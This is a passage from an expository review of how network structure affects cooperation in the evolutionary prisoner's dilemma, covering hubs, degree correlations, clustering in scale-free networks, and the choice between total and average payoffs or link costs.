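These clear divisions disappeared when degrees were unequal. At a mean degree of 6, the Erdős-Rényi graphs had more cooperation than the equal-degree graphs at every T that Durán and Mulet compared. Larger networks had more jumps, because they contain nodes with higher degrees and so more possible fractions. In a very large graph, cooperation should change almost continuously with T.

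The extra cooperation came from the better-connected nodes. Cooperators with more neighbours than anyone around them can survive at high T and spread cooperation again when conditions nearby improve. This is a small-scale version of what happens at the hubs of scale-free networks. *Robustness of Cooperation* cites this comparison as evidence that even slight inequality helps cooperators, although its own simulations use proportional imitation instead of copy-the-best.

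How much the initial share of cooperators mattered also depended on the degrees. On equal-degree graphs with degree above 5, the final share was almost the same for any starting share from 20 to 90 per cent. On Erdős-Rényi graphs, the same was true at low T for mean degrees of 5 or more, but at T = 5/3 the final share depended strongly on the starting share.

### Starting with fewer cooperators

Under proportional imitation, a low initial share of cooperators threatens cooperation more on Erdős-Rényi graphs than on Barabási-Albert networks, at least in the weak game. *Robustness of Cooperation* reports that once T was high enough, cooperation survived on the random graphs only if the initial share of cooperators exceeded a threshold. On the Barabási-Albert networks, average cooperation was above zero for any initial share, at every T at which the two strategies could coexist.

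The initial share of cooperators still affected the average level of cooperation on scale-free networks across the whole range of T, whereas on random graphs it did so mainly at high T. On both, the final level of cooperation usually rose with the initial share, then levelled off well before that share reached 100 per cent.

Most of this effect came from the switchers. Permanent cooperators count in full towards the final share of cooperators, while switchers count in proportion to the time they spend cooperating. For instance, if half the nodes are switchers that cooperate 40 per cent of the time, they add 20 percentage points.

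On the random graphs, the number of permanent cooperators did not depend on the starting share of cooperators. A larger starting share meant fewer permanent defectors and more switchers. On the Barabási-Albert networks, the number of permanent cooperators depended moderately on the starting share when T was below 1.7, and hardly at all above that. The permanent cooperators on these networks formed a single group containing the hubs, whatever the starting share.

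The same study also varied the network between these two types, using 2,000 nodes and a growth model that mixes preferential attachment with uniformly random linking. Cooperation declined smoothly as the nodes' degrees became more equal. With even a small departure from pure preferential attachment, a few runs produced several groups of permanent cooperators instead of a single one, and this became common as the proportion of random links increased.

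The researchers suspect that the splits begin there because of how the variance of the degrees behaves in infinite networks. The variance keeps growing with the size of a Barabási-Albert network, but stays finite when the fraction of nodes with degree k falls off faster than 1/k³. A similar difference determines whether an epidemic can spread at very low infection rates. The researchers did not test this idea, and networks of 2,000 nodes are poorly suited to testing it because the variance of their degrees is always finite.

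### Coexistence or coordination

Hubs also change how the current number of cooperators affects whether cooperation grows or shrinks. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, measured this with the "average gradient of selection". For each number of cooperators, they averaged the probability that the number rises by one in the next step minus the probability that it falls by one. Cooperation tends to grow when the gradient is positive.

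The simulations used S = 1 − T, which makes the game a donation game, and updated one node at a time by the Fermi rule. The networks had 1,000 nodes and a mean degree of 4. Each type of network was simulated 20 million times, from every possible initial share of cooperators, with 100,000 updating steps per run.

When a well-mixed population plays the prisoner's dilemma, the gradient is negative at every level of cooperation. On random graphs with equal degrees, it was positive when cooperators were fairly rare and negative when they were common. Cooperation therefore moved towards an intermediate level, which was lower for higher T, and stayed near it for a long time. Individuals still played a prisoner's dilemma with each neighbour, but the population behaved more like a well-mixed one playing the snowdrift game, where the two strategies coexist.

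This pattern takes time to develop. When cooperators are placed at random, the gradient is negative at first, so their share falls until copying has produced clusters. If cooperators become very common, defectors have many of them to exploit, and cooperation declines again.

On Barabási-Albert networks, the gradient was negative below a threshold share of cooperators, which rose with T, and positive above it, almost up to full cooperation. This is a coordination problem, as in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the better choice only if enough others cooperate. Isolated cooperators have difficulty taking over hubs. Once cooperators hold enough hubs, cooperation spreads quickly to the rest of the population.

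The threshold also fell during a run, as cooperators gathered around hubs. Pinheiro and colleagues show two runs at T = 1.25, both starting with half the population cooperating. In one, the share of cooperators stayed high long enough for the threshold to fall below it, and everyone ended up cooperating. In the other, the threshold never fell below the share of cooperators, and everyone ended up defecting.

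The contrast between the two types of network is clear, though the examples use different payoffs and strengths of selection. The time course for equal-degree graphs uses T = 1.01, where the benefit of cooperation is 101 times its cost, and β = 10. The two runs on Barabási-Albert networks use a benefit only five times the cost and β = 0.1, which makes copying much noisier. Pinheiro and colleagues report that the patterns are qualitatively the same under other copying rules. Under proportional imitation, a scale-free population may get stuck just short of full cooperation, because some defectors remain in places where they never copy anyone.

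A threshold on Barabási-Albert networks seems to conflict with *Robustness of Cooperation*, which found one only on Erdős-Rényi graphs. The payoffs probably explain much of the difference, since a low starting share of cooperators hurts cooperation more when S is negative. At T = 1.25 in the donation game, S is −0.25, so a cooperating hub earns a positive payoff only if more than a fifth of its neighbours cooperate. The two studies also measured different things, and average cooperation can be above zero for every initial share even if most runs that start with few cooperators end in full defection, as long as cooperators occasionally start on the right hubs.

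## Links between hubs and clustering inside scale-free networks

Two scale-free networks can differ in which nodes are linked even if each node has the same number of neighbours in both. Hubs may be linked to each other or only to nodes with few neighbours, and a hub's neighbours may or may not be linked among themselves, forming triangles with the hub. Both differences affect how much cooperation the network sustains, but most ways of changing one also change the other.

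### Three altered versions of the Barabási-Albert network

Santos and Pacheco tested this in their 2005 paper by altering Barabási-Albert networks with a mean degree of 4 in three ways:

- They kept every node's degree and wired the links at random, as in the configuration model.
- They grew the network with uniform instead of preferential attachment. In a network of 10,000 nodes, the oldest nodes then have only about 20 neighbours, compared with roughly 200 before.
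- They deleted the direct links between hubs.

Each change lowered cooperation at high T, though cooperation stayed above the level on regular networks. Uniform attachment changes the degrees, so that result mainly confirms that large hubs matter. The other two changes preserve most of the inequality in degree, so part of the cooperation on Barabási-Albert networks must depend on which nodes are linked to each other.

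In 2006, Santos and colleagues extended the comparison to other payoffs and found that random wiring also reduced cooperation in the stag hunt. Defectors could coexist with cooperators on the rewired networks at payoffs where they died out on the originals. Santos and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks grow. The oldest nodes end up with the most neighbours and tend to be linked to each other, which lets cooperating hubs form a compact group.

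The arrangement of permanent cooperators fits this explanation. On rewired networks, they can split into several groups instead of always forming a single group around the hubs. Poncela and colleagues attribute the lower cooperation to this fragmentation. Permanent defectors were arranged much as they were on the original networks, so rewiring seems to reduce cooperation by splitting up the cooperators rather than by improving the defectors' arrangement.

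### What random wiring changes

Random wiring removes other features besides links between hubs. *Cooperation in an evolutionary prisoner's dilemma on networks with degree-degree correlations* (Devlin and Treloar, 2009) used the weak prisoner's dilemma and proportional imitation to compare 64 grown networks with randomly wired versions that had the same degree distributions. The networks had 10,000 nodes and a mean degree of 4 or 6, and ranged from pure preferential attachment to Erdős-Rényi graphs.

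Devlin and Treloar's main measure is the average degree of a neighbour, which they find by picking a random node and then one of its neighbours at random. This average was 17.5 on one Barabási-Albert network with mean degree 4, and 15.2 on the randomly wired version. A formula they fitted to all their networks gives average cooperation, weighted towards high values of T, of about 80 per cent for the first and 70 per cent for the second. The formula accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in average cooperation between the networks.

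The higher average comes from poorly connected nodes, which are more likely to be attached to hubs in the grown network. This complicates the hub-link explanation, because well-connected nodes must then have neighbours with lower degrees, on average, than under random wiring. The sum of neighbours' degrees over all nodes is the same however the links are arranged, since a node with k neighbours is counted k times and contributes k each time.

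A few of the oldest hubs may still be linked to each other unusually often. But cooperation could also drop after random wiring because poorly connected nodes, which hubs convert most easily, lose their links to hubs. Deleting the links between hubs is a more direct test. The hubs lose some neighbours, but a hub with 200 neighbours can lose a few and still earn far more than the nodes around it.

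### Too many links between hubs

In 2007, Rong, Li and Wang tested whether more links between hubs would help cooperation. They rearranged the links of Barabási-Albert networks so that hubs were linked more often to other hubs (assortative networks) or more often to poorly connected nodes (disassortative networks).

Assortative networks had less cooperation. *Degree mixing in multilayer networks impedes the evolution of cooperation* (2014) summarises the explanation: defection spreads more easily when hubs are closely interconnected, while isolated hubs can be a refuge for cooperators. According to *Restricted connections among distinguished players support cooperation* (2008), disassortative networks had more cooperation when T was very large, but less at moderate T when copying was noisy.

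Two hubs without a direct link can't copy each other. At very high T, this protects a cooperating hub from successful defecting hubs, so some cooperation survives. At moderate T, where a cooperating hub would usually win in the end, the missing link stops it from spreading cooperation to a defecting hub.

Devlin and Treloar criticise the starting network in this experiment. The usual correlation coefficient for degrees is close to zero in a Barabási-Albert network, but the average degree of a node's neighbours still depends on the node's own degree. The rearrangement therefore added correlations to a network that already had some, which makes the effect of the added correlations hard to isolate.

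In *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021) covered a wider range of arrangements of links. They started from Barabási-Albert networks with 1,024 nodes and a mean degree of 4, and swapped pairs of links without changing any node's degree. To measure how strongly hubs were linked to hubs, they multiplied the degrees at the two ends of each link, added the products, and divided the sum by the largest total possible with the same degrees.

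Suppose two hubs with 50 neighbours each are linked to separate nodes with 2 neighbours each. Each link contributes 50 × 2 = 100, for a total of 200. If a swap links the hubs to each other and the other two nodes to each other, the links contribute 2,500 and 4, for a total of 2,504. The index therefore rises towards 1 as hubs become more interlinked. The lowest value Nath and colleagues could reach was about 0.3.

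In the weak game with proportional imitation, cooperation was highest when the index was between about 0.35 and 0.45, and much lower when it was close to 1. At T = 1.31, the ratio of cooperating to defecting hubs also peaked at an index of 0.4, and hubs mostly defected when the index was high. Networks with the same set of degrees could therefore have very different levels of cooperation.

Nath and colleagues argue that a defecting hub can turn the cooperating hubs linked to it into defectors. In their ten-node example with T = 1.01, a cooperating hub that compares itself with a linked defecting hub copies it with probability 0.207. More links between hubs make such comparisons more frequent. A hub with 21 neighbours compares itself with any particular neighbour about once in 21 generations, but if five of the 21 are defecting hubs, it compares itself with one of them about once in four generations.

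The swaps may also reduce cooperation by separating poorly connected nodes from hubs. As the example with four nodes shows, linking two hubs can leave two poorly connected nodes linked to each other instead of to hubs. In a strongly assortative network, many nodes therefore have only neighbours of similar degree, and cooperators do badly in that arrangement under proportional imitation. The experiment does not show how much of the decline comes from this separation and how much from hubs copying defecting hubs.

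Other studies also find an intermediate optimum. Cheng, Dai and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Prisoners' Dilemma Game on Scale-Free Networks with Degree-Degree Correlation*, report that cooperation showed "resonance-like behavior", peaking at an intermediate correlation between neighbours' degrees. *Restricted connections among distinguished players* found a similar optimum on a regular lattice rather than a scale-free network, where a distinguished group of players sometimes had temporary long-range links to each other. Cooperation did best when these links were rare but not absent, and it could then survive at every T from 1 to 2.

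In *The different cooperative behaviors on a kind of scale-free networks*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2013) also compared networks with identical degrees. They found that direct links among the best-connected nodes had a crucial influence on cooperation in both the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game.

### Adding triangles

A Barabási-Albert network with 10,000 nodes and a mean degree of 4 has a clustering coefficient of about 0.001, so it has too few triangles to explain why such networks sustain so much cooperation. More triangles might still increase cooperation, as they do on lattices.

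Santos and Pacheco found especially high cooperation on networks grown by the model of Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Samukhin, an early indication that clustering may promote cooperation. In this model, each neighbour that a node gains is also linked to one of its existing neighbours, so a node with k neighbours has k − 1 links among them and a clustering coefficient of 2/k. The average over all nodes is about 0.74, higher than the 0.5 that Szabó and Fáth give. The degrees follow the same power law as in the Barabási-Albert model, but the two models may also link hubs differently, so the higher cooperation can't be attributed to clustering alone.

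Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008) tested this more systematically in *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*. They used a growth model by Holme and Kim in which each new node makes its first link by preferential attachment. With probability p, each further link goes to a random neighbour of the node it linked to first, which creates a triangle. Otherwise, the link is made by preferential attachment again. Raising p adds triangles without changing the power law that the degrees follow.

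The networks had 5,000 nodes and a mean degree of about 6, with clustering coefficients from almost 0 to 0.65. Assenza and colleagues ran the weak game under proportional imitation and averaged 1,000 runs for each setting, each on a newly grown network. The effect of clustering depended on T:

| Range of T | Almost no clustering | Clustering coefficient of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Cooperation falls steadily | Nearly everyone cooperates |
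| 2 to 2.5 | Cooperation declines more gradually | Cooperation collapses to zero |

Clustering thus helped throughout the usual range of the prisoner's dilemma, and the sudden collapse came only above it.

Assenza and colleagues attribute the benefit to the triangles around hubs. Many poorly connected nodes in a Barabási-Albert network depend on a hub for their earnings and follow its strategy. If these nodes are also linked to each other, they earn something even when the hub defects. Suppose a hub with 20 cooperating neighbours switches to defection at T = 1.5 and earns 30. A neighbour with no other links earns nothing and will certainly copy the hub in the next generation. A neighbour with one other link, to another of the hub's cooperating neighbours, earns 1. It compares itself with the hub only half the time, so its chance of defecting falls to 48 per cent. Some neighbours are then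 still cooperating if the hub soon returns to cooperation.

On networks without triangles, hubs are the last to defect as T rises, so cooperation declines gradually. In the collapse above T = 2 on highly clustered networks, defectors have already spread to nodes of every degree, including hubs, by the time average cooperation falls to 35 per cent. Assenza and colleagues suggest that this is why cooperation then disappears so quickly.

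These experiments come closer than most to isolating the effect of triangles. The average degree of a node's neighbours barely depended on the node's own degree, and the correlation coefficient was close to zero at every level of clustering. But by Devlin and Treloar's argument, a coefficient near zero doesn't rule out every difference in which nodes link to which. Nath and colleagues also object that the exact list of degrees probably changed along with the clustering. This is unlikely to matter much, because each result averages 1,000 networks with the same degree distribution.

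Nath and colleagues also doubt that clustering matters in general, because cooperation in their experiment fell while the clustering around cooperating hubs rose. But that clustering rose because hubs became linked to each other, which can reduce cooperation for other reasons. Their result shows that triangles among hubs don't make up for too many links between hubs. It provides little evidence about triangles between a hub and its poorly connected neighbours, which are the ones that matter in Assenza and colleagues' explanation.

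### Many triangles but distant hubs

Klemm and Eguíluz designed a growth model that produces many triangles but keeps hubs far apart. They based it on citation networks, where old papers gradually stop being cited. The network always has m active nodes, and each new node links to all of them and becomes active itself. One of the m + 1 active nodes then becomes inactive and gains no further links. Nodes with more neighbours are less likely to become inactive, so a few stay active long enough to become hubs.

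The result, called a structured scale-free network, is a long chain of tightly knit groups. With suitable settings, it has the same power law as a Barabási-Albert network and a clustering coefficient of about 5/6. Li, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks*, compared the two types with 10,000 nodes each. The shortest route between two hubs with at least 50 neighbours passed through more than 100 intermediate nodes on average in the structured network, but only slightly more than one in the Barabási-Albert network.

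In the weak game with proportional imitation, everyone cooperated on both the structured and the Barabási-Albert networks up to T = 1.4. Above that, cooperation fell rapidly on the structured networks. At T = 2 and a mean degree of 4, it was half the level on Barabási-Albert networks. At a mean degree of 8, it was zero, compared with about 40 per cent on Barabási-Albert networks. Slow spreading along the chain is unlikely to explain the lower cooperation, because Li and colleagues let each population settle for 50,000 generations.

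Li and colleagues explain the difference with two hubs that have 50 neighbours each. At T = 1.5, one hub starts as a defector, and the other hub and all the neighbours start as cooperators. If the hubs are linked, the cooperating hub eventually converts the other to cooperation, as in the earlier example, and cooperation returns. When Li and colleagues place ten nodes between the hubs, the defecting hub still converts its neighbours to defection, but it remains a defector while the nodes in between keep switching strategies, as with Floría and colleagues' rival hubs.

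The structured and Holme-Kim networks both have many triangles and the same power law, but the structured network has less cooperation than a Barabási-Albert network and the Holme-Kim network has more. High clustering therefore isn't enough when hubs are far apart, but it can raise cooperation well above the Barabási-Albert level when they are close together. Links between hubs can also help without triangles, since deleting these links lowers cooperation on networks with almost no triangles.

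It's harder to say how much triangles and links between hubs each contribute. The structured network changes both at once and makes paths between all nodes much longer, so hub distance may not be the only cause of its lower cooperation. No experiment here varied triangles and links between hubs independently while keeping every degree and the typical path length fixed. The evidence also comes mostly from the weak prisoner's dilemma, where S is 0.

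### Clusters in a hidden space

Kleineberg used negative values of S and the Fermi rule, with β = 2. In this model, the hidden space is a disc, and nodes near each other tend to be linked. Hubs lie near the centre, and the angle between two nodes represents how similar they are. A network built this way has many triangles because two nodes that are both close to a third are usually close to each other.

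At T = 1.2 and S = −0.2, Kleineberg started with a random half of the nodes cooperating. Cooperation first declined while the remaining cooperators became concentrated at certain angles, then spread from there. Some runs reached nearly full cooperation or nearly full defection. In others, stable clusters remained, and strategies changed only at their borders.

Kleineberg tested whether these clusters or the hubs protect cooperators better by varying which half of the population cooperated at the start. The game had T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, so the benefit of cooperation was three times its cost. The networks had 20,000 nodes and a mean degree of about 6.

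| Initial cooperators | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Placed at random | Very little cooperation |
| A connected group, regardless of position | Very little cooperation |
| Mostly hubs | High cooperation if degrees are very unequal, especially with many triangles |
| All nodes in one half of the disc | Cooperators survive if clustering is high and degrees are not too unequal |

The failure of the connected group shows that cooperators need few links to defectors as well as links to each other. Nodes at similar angles have most of their links among themselves, and more triangles mean fewer links to distant parts of the disc. Hubs weaken this protection from defectors because they have neighbours at many angles. Very unequal degrees therefore helped cooperation when cooperators started on the hubs, but hurt it when they started as a cluster in the hidden space.

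The same contrast appeared in two real networks. On a map of internet connections, which had very unequal degrees and a clustering coefficient of 0.22, starting with cooperators on the hubs worked better than starting with them in a cluster in the hidden space. The cluster worked better on a network of scientific co-authors, which had less unequal degrees and a coefficient of 0.66.

Kleineberg estimates that such clusters survive in networks with more than about 1,000 nodes, a clustering coefficient above 0.5 and a power-law exponent above 2.5. Barabási-Albert networks have an exponent of 3, so clustering is the only one of these conditions that large ones don't meet. On large networks, the final share of cooperators levelled off near 50 per cent, the same as at the start, so the clusters survived but did not spread. Dividing the same number of cooperators into many smaller clusters reduced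 cooperation, because a larger share of their links then led to defectors.

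## Total payoffs, average payoffs and the cost of a link

In the classic simulations, hubs earn more than other nodes because each node's payoff is its total from all its games. A hub with 200 neighbours can earn fifty times as much as a node with four. If every game has a cost, or if nodes compare average earnings instead of totals, this advantage shrinks or disappears, and scale-free networks lose most of their extra cooperation.

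### A constant that matters only when degrees differ

Suppose each game costs both players h, whatever they do. A node i with k_i neighbours then earns P_i − hk_i instead of P_i, and its lead over node j is

(P_i − hk_i) − (P_j − hk_j) = (P_i − P_j) − h(k_i − k_j).

If the two nodes have the same degree, the last term is zero and the cost doesn't affect which of them copies the other. If their degrees differ, the cost lowers the better-connected node's payoff by more. At h = 0.3, a hub with 200 neighbours loses 58.8 more than a node with four.

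Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci (2007), in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, raised a problem with Santos and Pacheco's results. In a well-mixed population, adding the same constant to all four payoffs leaves the replicator equation unchanged, so theorists can set the payoff for mutual defection to 0 for convenience. With total payoffs and unequal degrees, that choice affects the outcome. Multiplying all the payoffs by a positive constant still doesn't affect it under proportional imitation, because the payoff gap and the denominator change by the same factor.

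The feedback that removes defecting hubs depends on defectors earning little from each other. With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual defection is worth 1, so a defecting hub with 200 defecting neighbours earns 200. A node with four neighbours can earn at most 20, so the hub will never copy one.

Tomassini and colleagues tested such shifts in the weak game on Barabási-Albert networks with 10,000 nodes and a mean degree of 4. Subtracting 1 from every payoff reduced cooperation. Adding 5 made the results unpredictable, with high cooperation in some runs and widespread defection in others. With 5 added, mutual cooperation is worth 6 and mutual defection 5. A cooperating hub with 200 cooperating neighbours then earns 1,200, but a defecting hub with more than 240 defecting neighbours earns more, so the outcome can depend heavily on which strategy spreads to the largest hubs first.

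### When every link has a cost

*Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (Masuda, 2007) treated the constant as a real cost of taking part in a game. Its simulations compared Barabási-Albert networks with a mean degree of 8 to random graphs in which every node had eight neighbours. Both kinds of network had 5,000 nodes, half of which cooperated at first. Nodes used proportional imitation with total payoffs, and each run lasted 5,000 generations.

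On the equal-degree graphs, the cost made no difference, as the algebra predicts. On the scale-free networks, the weak game had three ranges:

| Cost per game, h | Nodes that spread their strategy | Cooperation compared with the equal-degree graph |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.24 | Hubs | Higher |
| From 0.24 to about 2 | Poorly connected nodes | Higher only up to T = 1.4 at h = 0.3 and up to T = 1.1 at h = 0.6; no gain at h = 1 |
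| Above about 2 | Poorly connected nodes | Apparently higher, because the population has not settled |

At T = 1.5, Masuda found that payoffs rose with degree when the cost of a link, h, was below 0.24 and fell with degree when it was higher. This threshold is about a quarter of the payoff from mutual cooperation, which is 1 before the cost is subtracted. Above the threshold, hubs also changed strategy more often than other nodes, whereas at low costs they changed less often.

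A cooperator gains 1 − h from each cooperating neighbour and loses h to each defecting one, so having more neighbours raises its earnings only if more than a fraction h of them cooperate. If a quarter of a cooperating hub's 200 neighbours cooperate, the hub earns 50 at h = 0 but −10 at h = 0.3. A defector with four defecting neighbours loses only 1.2 at h = 0.3. During the early drop in cooperation, even a modest link cost can therefore make cooperating hubs earn less than their neighbours before those neighbours have switched to cooperating. At h = 1, a cooperator cannot earn more than 0 however many neighbours it has.

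The third range looks favourable to cooperation only because strategies change slowly. At h = 2 and T = 1.5, a node with four neighbours loses at most 8. A cooperator with eight or more neighbours loses at least 8, and so does a defector with 16 or more, so the node with four neighbours never copies either. About half the population was still cooperating after 5,000 generations, whatever T was, and some nodes kept their initial strategies for more than 300,000. Masuda expects cooperation to fall further in the very long run.

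Masuda reports the same three ranges in the donation game, where neither Erdős-Rényi graphs nor randomly wired scale-free networks raised cooperation in the two higher ones. In the snowdrift game, scale-free networks had more cooperation only when the cost of a link was close to zero or negative, though this cost reduced cooperation less than it did in the prisoner's dilemma.

### A sudden drop at a critical cost

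Cooperation on a scale-free network can collapse abruptly as the cost of a link rises. Miękisz, Mohamadichamgavi and Łącki (2024), in *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on scale-free networks*, simulated the weak game with total payoffs on networks of 10,000 nodes. Nodes updated one at a time. Each copied its most successful neighbour unless its own strategy had earned more, and made a mistake once in a thousand updates. Each run had 100,000 rounds to settle.

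At T = 1.5 and a mean degree of 12, almost everyone on the Barabási-Albert networks cooperated when the cost of a link was 0.4. At 0.48, the population settled into a mixture of cooperators and defectors. At 0.46, it kept switching between these two states. Erdős-Rényi graphs showed no such jump. They had less cooperation than the Barabási-Albert networks at low costs and more at high costs.

Miękisz and colleagues estimate the critical cost by placing a single defector among cooperators. With a mean degree of 8 and T = 1.5, a typical defector has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8 × (1.5 − h), where h is the cost of a link. Those neighbours have about 18.4 neighbours each on average, because following a link tends to lead to well-connected nodes. Such a neighbour earns 1 from everyone except the defector and loses h on every link, so it earns 17.4 − 18.4h. It earns more than the defector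 when h = 0, but each increase in h reduces its payoff more than twice as much as the defector's. The two payoffs are equal when h is about 0.52, or about 0.21 if T = 1.9.

According to Miękisz and colleagues, these estimates agree well with their simulations at a mean degree of 8. The estimates are still rough, because the calculation compares two average nodes and ignores differences in how hubs and other nodes fare. At a mean degree of 12, the same formula gives about 0.55 for T = 1.5, noticeably higher than the 0.46 at which the simulated population switched back and forth.

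The critical cost also fell when the payoff for mutual defection was higher. It is a different quantity from Masuda's 0.24, which marks the point where hubs stop earning more than other nodes and comes from another copying rule.

### Dividing by the number of neighbours

If each node divides its total payoff by its degree k, a constant cost h per link no longer matters, because the average becomes P/k − h and every node loses the same amount. But hubs also lose their advantage, since no cooperator can average more than 1.

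In one example, a cooperating hub has 200 neighbours, all cooperators except one defector, whose only neighbours are the hub and one other cooperator. At T = 1.5, the hub's total payoff is 199 and the defector's is 3, but their average payoffs per link are 0.995 and 1.5. The hub never copies the defector if players compare totals, but if they compare averages, it copies the defector about one time in three when it draws this neighbour for comparison.

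Tomassini and colleagues reran Santos and Pacheco's experiment with average payoffs and found much less cooperation, roughly the level seen on regular and random graphs. Masuda notes that Santos and Pacheco had themselves found, in *A new route to the evolution of cooperation* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2006), that averaging undermines the benefit of unequal degrees.

Averaging payoffs does help a population that already cooperates withstand defection by its hubs. Tomassini and colleagues let populations settle and then switched one to five cooperating hubs to defection. At T = 1.8 with total payoffs, about one run in six had not recovered after another 6,000 generations. With average payoffs, the switches had no noticeable effect.

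### Mixtures of total and average

Real earnings may lie somewhere between the two extremes. Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, gave each node the payoff

αP + (1 − α)P/k,

where P is its total and k its degree. At α = 1 nodes compare totals, and at α = 0 they compare averages. The networks were Barabási-Albert networks with a mean degree of 4, and the nodes updated one at a time by proportional imitation.

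Cooperation fell continuously as α decreased, and at α = 0 cooperators were almost extinct above T = 1.2. Tomassini and colleagues found a similar steady decline when they divided total payoffs by k^d and raised d from 0 to 1.

Cooperators still held most of the hubs when α was close to zero. Szolnoki and colleagues found that strategies spread mainly from well-connected to poorly connected nodes for every α above zero, and that the direction reversed only at α = 0, when nodes compared pure averages. At low α, however, cooperators repeatedly lost hubs to defectors for a time, which kept cooperation from spreading to the rest of the network.

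A small share of the total can protect the largest hubs without protecting most other cooperators, as a simple example shows. A defector has four cooperating neighbours at T = 1.5, and one of these cooperators has no other defecting neighbours. The table gives the smallest number of neighbours this cooperator needs to earn more than the defector, and how many nodes in a Barabási-Albert network of 10,000 have at least that many.

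| α | Defector's payoff | Neighbours the cooperator needs | Nodes with at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | about 830 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 8 | about 830 |
| 0.1 | 1.95 | 13 | about 330 |
| 0.01 | 1.545 | 59 | about 17 |
| 0 | 1.5 | No number is enough | 0 |

Few defectors have only cooperating neighbours for long, so this test is demanding. But the protected group shrinks gradually, and the largest hubs leave it last, which fits the simulations.

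Hubs may also help cooperators through their influence on other players' strategies, rather than through higher payoffs. *Diversity of reproduction rate supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game* (2008) studies populations in which some players are less able than others to pass on their strategies. It reports that a strong enough restriction let cooperation dominate scale-free networks again, even with payoffs divided by degree.

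### Averages when cooperators start out rare

When cooperators invade a population of defectors, the gap in cooperation between total and average payoffs narrows as the mean degree rises. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* started with 5,000 defectors on randomly rewired Barabási-Albert networks and flipped a random node's strategy with probability 0.005 at each update. In the weak game, total payoffs still produced more cooperation than average payoffs, but raising the mean degree from 4 to 16 decreased cooperation with total payoffs and increased it with average payoffs.

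The proposed explanation for the increase is that rare cooperators are more likely to be linked to each other when everyone has more neighbours. Cooperation also spread from poorly connected nodes more often with average payoffs than with total payoffs. Cooperators did much worse in the donation game than in the weak game, whether payoffs were totalled or averaged. The differences seen in the weak game appeared in the donation game only when the cost of cooperating was about a tenth of the benefit or less.

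### When more contacts bring more income

Total payoffs make sense when each contact is a separate source of income and a player can deal with all of them. A trader with twice as many customers may well earn twice as much. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009) argue in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* that people with many contacts may have better social skills or more opportunities, and that averages hide this advantage. Xie, Shi and Lin (2017) object in *Impact of interaction style and degree on the evolution of cooperation* that averages can leave hubs with far lower payoffs than ordinary players, although leaders and well-known people generally earn more.

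Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014) point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* that averaging payoffs also changes the game itself. Consider a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 on a star with 200 outer nodes. With total payoffs, every cooperator loses 1 to give another player 3. With average payoffs, a cooperating outer node still loses 1, but it raises the hub's payoff by only 3/200, or 0.015. The hub loses 1/200 to give an outer node 3. Most players therefore face a benefit-to-cost ratio far below the original 3. Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that only total payoffs allow a meaningful comparison between networks with different degrees.

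The main argument for using average payoffs is that people have limited time. Someone with 200 friends probably sees each of them less often than someone with four does. If both spend the same number of hours with friends, the average payoff measures what they get from those hours better than the total does.

Tomassini and colleagues also suggest that average payoffs roughly capture the cost of maintaining relationships. This argument is weaker, because a fixed cost per link cancels out when players compare averages. A real cost can make additional links harmful, while averaging only makes them neutral. Masuda represents the cost more directly by subtracting an amount h for each link.

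A high cost also makes it unclear why players would keep so many links. Tomassini and colleagues note that links cost nothing to form in the Barabási-Albert model, and that costs should affect which network develops. Masuda kept the network fixed and accepts that, at very high costs, players who could cut links would all end up isolated. But in environmental problems and political conflicts, people may have to take part even when the best available result is a small loss.

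Luthi and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on an arbitrary constant but still lets hubs earn more. They subtract the payoff a player could guarantee from what the player earns in each game, then add up the results. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting guarantees at least the payoff for mutual defection. When they varied that payoff from 0 to 1 on Barabási-Albert networks with 4,900 nodes, their measure produced more cooperation than average payoffs but less than ordinary total payoffs.

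In the weak game, mutual defection is already worth 0, so this measure leaves Santos and Pacheco's payoffs unchanged. It also removes any cost per game, since the cost lowers the guaranteed payoff by the same amount. It therefore suits cases where the constant only reflects the choice of payoff scale, but not cases where links have a real cost.

### Limiting the number of games

A model can also represent limited time directly by limiting the number of games each player plays. *Games on graphs* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes the neighbours a player can reach from those it deals with in a given round. In this version, each player's payoff comes from one game with a randomly chosen neighbour, as in Iyer and Killingback's simulations. Over many rounds, this gives the same expected payoff as averaging over all neighbours.

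Single random games and averages still gave different results, because players copy after each round. Suppose a cooperator and a defector each have two cooperators among four neighbours, and T = 1.5. Their average payoffs are 0.5 and 0.75, so the defector always earns more. If each plays one random neighbour, the cooperator earns 1 and the defector 0 in a quarter of the rounds, and the defector may then copy the cooperator. In their examples on a square lattice, Zhang and colleagues found more cooperation with single random games than with averages, and the starting share of cooperators hardly mattered. The difference was most visible where S was below 0 and T below 1, so it is weaker evidence about the prisoner's dilemma, in which T is above 1.

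Xie and colleagues used total payoffs but limited every player to W games per round. Well-connected players chose their partners first, and a game took place only if the partner was also below the limit. On Barabási-Albert networks with a mean degree of 4, cooperation in the weak prisoner's dilemma rose with W. At W = 4, cooperation was much less common than on a ring of degree 4. Even at T = 1.01, all the hubs defected and earned nothing, which split the cooperators into small groups. More hubs cooperated at W = 6 and W = 8, even though T was higher (1.2 and 1.3).

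Cooperation also depended on how players chose their partners. When players preferred well-connected partners, hubs played mainly with each other, and at W = 16 and T = 1.7 many of them defected. With random partners, all the hubs cooperated. Preferring well-connected partners had an effect similar to adding too many links between hubs, although the network itself did not change.

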